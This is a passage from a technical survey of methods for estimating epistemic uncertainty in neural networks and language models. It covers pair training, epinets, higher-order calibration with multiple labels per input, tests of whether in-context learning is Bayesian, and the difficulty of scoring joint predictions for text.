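In this task, the ratio should be close to the model's probability that the statement is true, provided the choice of wording does not depend on the digit. The results are consistent with this, since two phrasings of "six" get similar confidence and "even" gets about 50%, as expected from a model that does not know the digit. The raw probabilities are all below 3% and show neither pattern.

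Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs, the share of its answers that a real expert would never give is at most 1 minus its average confidence ratio. Such a model, if it answers only when this ratio is above 0.95, would therefore make these errors at most 5% of the time. In the experiment, the error rate was usually slightly below this limit. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible with good calibration, and in rare cases it reached about 10,000. This mostly happened after malformed first answers. Johnson and colleagues therefore rejected answers whose ratio was far from 1 in either direction. This kept more answers, with fewer errors, than filtering by probability or by how often the model gave equivalent answers.

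In another test, an 85-million-parameter transformer imitated experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch was unsafe, but the model was shown this only half the time. Ordinary imitation would lead it to cross at random when it lacked this information. With the confidence filter, it took the path around the lake instead.

The same study includes an independent test of the epinet on images with many human labels. CIFAR-10H contains the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by at least 50 people, so the researchers could compare each model's reported epistemic variance with its actual squared error. Every method trained on two labels per image, but only the pair-trained networks saw them as pairs. The figures are averages over eight runs:

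| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Calibration error of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Ordinary network, with all uncertainty counted as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

The epinet's reported error was about a fifth of its actual error. On a harder version, with extra classes and scrambled pixels, the epinet's reported error was closer to its actual error than the ensemble's was. The epinet reported 0.087 against an actual 0.163, and the ensemble 0.014 against 0.148. The ordinary network trained on pairs was much closer in that test too, at 0.134 against 0.154.

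This result is less favorable to epinets than the ImageNet comparison, and it uses a measure that does not give a model a better score for treating all uncertainty as epistemic. But the researchers tuned all methods for ordinary likelihood, and an epinet's variance depends heavily on the scale of its prior function, so different tuning might have narrowed the gap.

Pair training needs two independent answers to each question, which ordinary text almost never provides because a passage usually has one continuation. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs only for fine-tuning, which is more realistic than collecting them for pretraining, but they did not test this approach on a large model.

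### Several answers to each input

Higher-order calibration (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues) uses k labels per input and can correct a model after training. It groups inputs for which the model makes similar predictions, collects k labels for each input, and records how each input's labels are split among the possible answers. For a new input, the corrected model outputs all the splits recorded for that input's group. Disagreement among the labels for a single input counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and differences in the splits between inputs count as epistemic uncertainty.

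They applied this to a ResNet, using half of CIFAR-10H to make the correction and half to test it. They sorted the images into 100 groups by predicted class and the probability the model gave it. Estimates of how much people disagree became more accurate as k grew, with a clear benefit beyond two labels. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views or close crops that people recognise easily. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly of poor quality, and the annotators had disagreed about them.

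In theory, using k labels instead of infinitely many adds an error of at most (number of classes)/(2√k), on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. With ten classes and 50 labels, this bound is 0.71, which is a weak guarantee. Lowering it to 0.1 takes 2,500 labels per image. The experiment suggests that far fewer labels can be useful in practice, but even ten independent labels per input is more than most datasets have.

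One exception is a small model that learns from a larger one. The larger model can answer the same question repeatedly, so collecting more labels takes only computation. But the small model learns to estimate its uncertainty about the larger model's answers, and the larger model's own epistemic uncertainty counts as aleatoric. The LLaMA experiments above have the same limitation.

### Is learning from context Bayesian?

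Repeated prompting assumes that a language model updates its beliefs correctly when it reads an answer. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti justifies this assumption when the sequence of answers is *exchangeable*, meaning that the model gives every ordering of them the same probability. The model's predictions are then exactly those of a Bayesian learner inferring some unknown quantity, even if nobody specified that quantity or a prior for it.

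*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) simulates long runs of answers and measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the average varies from run to run, as in the bandit algorithm that fills in missing rewards. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) applies the same idea to written answers, such as those of a student whose understanding a program is assessing.

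Ye and Namkoong also point out that the usual training loss for a sequence is its joint log loss. In that sense, language models already train on joint predictions, but these are predictions of successive tokens in a document, where order matters. Exchangeability can hold only between larger units, such as separate question-and-answer pairs. Standard transformers do not guarantee it there either, because they encode the position of every token.

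A weaker condition, which is easier to check, is that a model's prediction should not change on average when answers it generated are added to its prompt. In the example at the start of this section, the average probability of "yes" on the second answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, the same as on the first. If a first answer of "no" lowered the probability only to 0.35, the average would be 0.68, and the model would have become more confident without any new information. A sequence of predictions that meets this condition is a *martingale*.

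In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this question on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. In one experiment, a model read 50 results from a biased coin and generated more. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, though GPT-4 often did not. Deviations were more common over 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed to behave like a Bayesian learner with numbers from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly failed on a simple medical task written in words.

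The longer the run, the more likely a model is to depart from correct updating at least once. If the chance is 1% at each step, this happens in 22% of runs of 25 steps and 63% of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues therefore emphasise the short runs. They also measured how fast the models' epistemic uncertainty shrank as the number of observed tosses grew. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and closer to the correct rate in Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model.

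These models are several generations old, and people rarely ask them about coin tosses. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with Llama 3.1 8B on commonsense multiple-choice questions. They told the model to answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence. Its average prediction drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers drawn in separate conversations removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a steady average is necessary for correct updating but not sufficient.

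Even a perfect result would not rule out copying. Suppose an urn holds three red balls and two blue ones, and each ball drawn is put back with 15 more of the same colour. The chance of red is 0.6 at first, 0.9 after a red draw and 0.15 after a blue one, the same probabilities as in the yes-or-no example. Each draw simply makes its own colour more likely next time, yet the draws are exactly exchangeable and would pass every test in this literature. These tests can therefore show that a model's joint predictions are incoherent, but checking whether coherent predictions are right requires real answers.

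Failing the tests is not necessarily serious either. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that the failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction but not predictions close to it. How much a failure matters depends on the total excess log loss, which is the sum of the excess at each step. Even an excess of 0.001 nats per answer adds up to 0.1 nats over 100 answers, and the bound on decisions given earlier would then allow a loss in expected reward of up to √(2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.45.

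*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which small transformers approximated the exact Bayesian answer, but it warns that this result does not automatically carry over to natural-language prompts. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's initial belief predicts the direction in which its belief moves as it reasons. A Bayesian reasoner's initial belief should not predict this direction. If a model's does, its reasoning may simply be reinforcing that initial belief.

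### An epinet for next-token prediction

Adding an epinet to a text generator would avoid the copying problem, since the variation would come from the epistemic index rather than the context. In *Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks*, Verma, Tran and colleagues (2023) made what they describe as the first attempt to do this. They froze Llama 2 7B and trained an epinet with about 22 million parameters to adjust its next-token predictions. They hoped better uncertainty estimates would make the model more truthful.

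An ordinary epinet would need a very large output layer for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so Verma and colleagues passed the epinet's output through Llama 2's final layer, which already converts internal values into token scores. They combined the result with DoLa, an existing method that compares the model's late and early layers to favour factual answers.

They tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows accuracy when a question has one correct option and when it has several:

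| Model | One correct option | Several correct options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.285 | 0.434 |
| With DoLa | 0.312 | 0.621 |
| With DoLa and an epinet, after 1 pass through the data | 0.313 | 0.611 |
| After 50 passes | 0.251 | 0.481 |
| After 100 passes | 0.273 | 0.385 |

The epinet made almost no difference after one pass, and after 100 the model was worse than plain Llama 2 on both tasks. Verma and colleagues blame overfitting, and their training setup supports that explanation. Their code held all the training data in memory, which limited them to about 67,000 tokens from 600 web paragraphs. They also considered training complete when the loss settled below 0.1. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of 90% on the correct next token, which a model can reach on ordinary web text only by memorising the text.

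The study therefore provides little evidence on whether epinets can work for text generation. It also never measured joint predictions. TruthfulQA scores one answer at a time, and an epinet hardly changes marginal predictions even where it works well, as in the image experiments. A fairer test would train on far more text and score answers to related questions together.

In early 2024, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues described the wider record as promising on small models and simple classification tasks, with limited success elsewhere. The later work on reward models used much larger language models, but its epistemic networks predicted which of two answers a rater would prefer rather than the next token.

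### Why joint scoring is hard for text

A joint log loss is easy to compute because it depends only on the probability of the combination of outcomes that occurred, which a language model provides for any text. The hard part is finding a set of inputs on which the score is meaningful.

Language model training data contain billions of contexts that rarely repeat, so nearly all have only one recorded next token and no second answer to compare it with. Two random contexts are also almost certain to be unrelated. Dyadic sampling solves this problem for images by repeating inputs, but when a language model can read its earlier answers, repetition mostly tests copying. A model that copies the recorded answer gets a better joint score than one that treats the repeats as independent, whether or not it understands the question.

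The size of a language model's vocabulary makes it hard to collect enough answers per context. With ten classes, there are 55 possible pairs of labels if order is ignored, and the theorem by Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues requires about 8,200 labelled pairs per group of inputs to reduce the error to 0.1. With 32,000 tokens, there are 512 million possible pairs, and the same formula gives about 71 billion labelled pairs. This is a worst-case figure, and in most contexts only a few tokens are plausible, but a method that works for ten classes still does not transfer directly to text.

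Free-form answers add another complication, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Six" and "Sure, that's six" should count as agreement, while a model that copies a phrase without its content should get no credit. Evaluators have to group answers by meaning, usually with another language model, and grouping errors affect the score.

Pairs of different questions that depend on the same fact would avoid much of this. Suppose a model is unsure whether a treaty was signed in 1921 or 1925. The first question could be what year it was signed, and the second who was president at the time. A good joint prediction links each year to the right president, and copying does not help because the two answers share no words. But people would have to write such pairs and find facts the model is unsure about.

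### How large models are tested now

Tests of large models still mostly score one answer at a time. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 80 models with up to 671 billion parameters. It scored one answer per question, using expected calibration error and a test of whether a model's stated uncertainty can be used to decide which questions to decline.

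*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five of the strongest models of late 2025 on forecasting events listed on a prediction market. All were overconfident. The expected calibration error was 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, and 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Four of the five did worse than always forecasting the base rate. Joint forecasts built from marginal forecasts with errors this large would also be poor, so ordinary calibration is still worth improving first for this kind of question.

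Software for estimating uncertainty mostly follows the same pattern. For language models, *probly* (2026), a library released in November, generates several responses to a prompt and measures how much their meanings differ, which is again a marginal measure. The library's tests on ImageNet found that the ranking of methods depends on the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Work that treats aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately is often limited to classification. *JUCAL*, for example, tested its calibration method on text classification, using ensembles of fine-tuned language models with 17 to 770 million parameters.

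Forecasting may be the easiest place to start scoring the joint predictions of large models. Many events on prediction markets depend on each other, such as a central bank's decisions in March and in June, and their outcomes eventually become known. A tester could ask for the probability of the first event, then for the probability of the second under each outcome of the first. Multiplying these gives a joint prediction that the tester can score once both results are known. The model makes its forecasts before either event happens, so it has no existing answer to copy.
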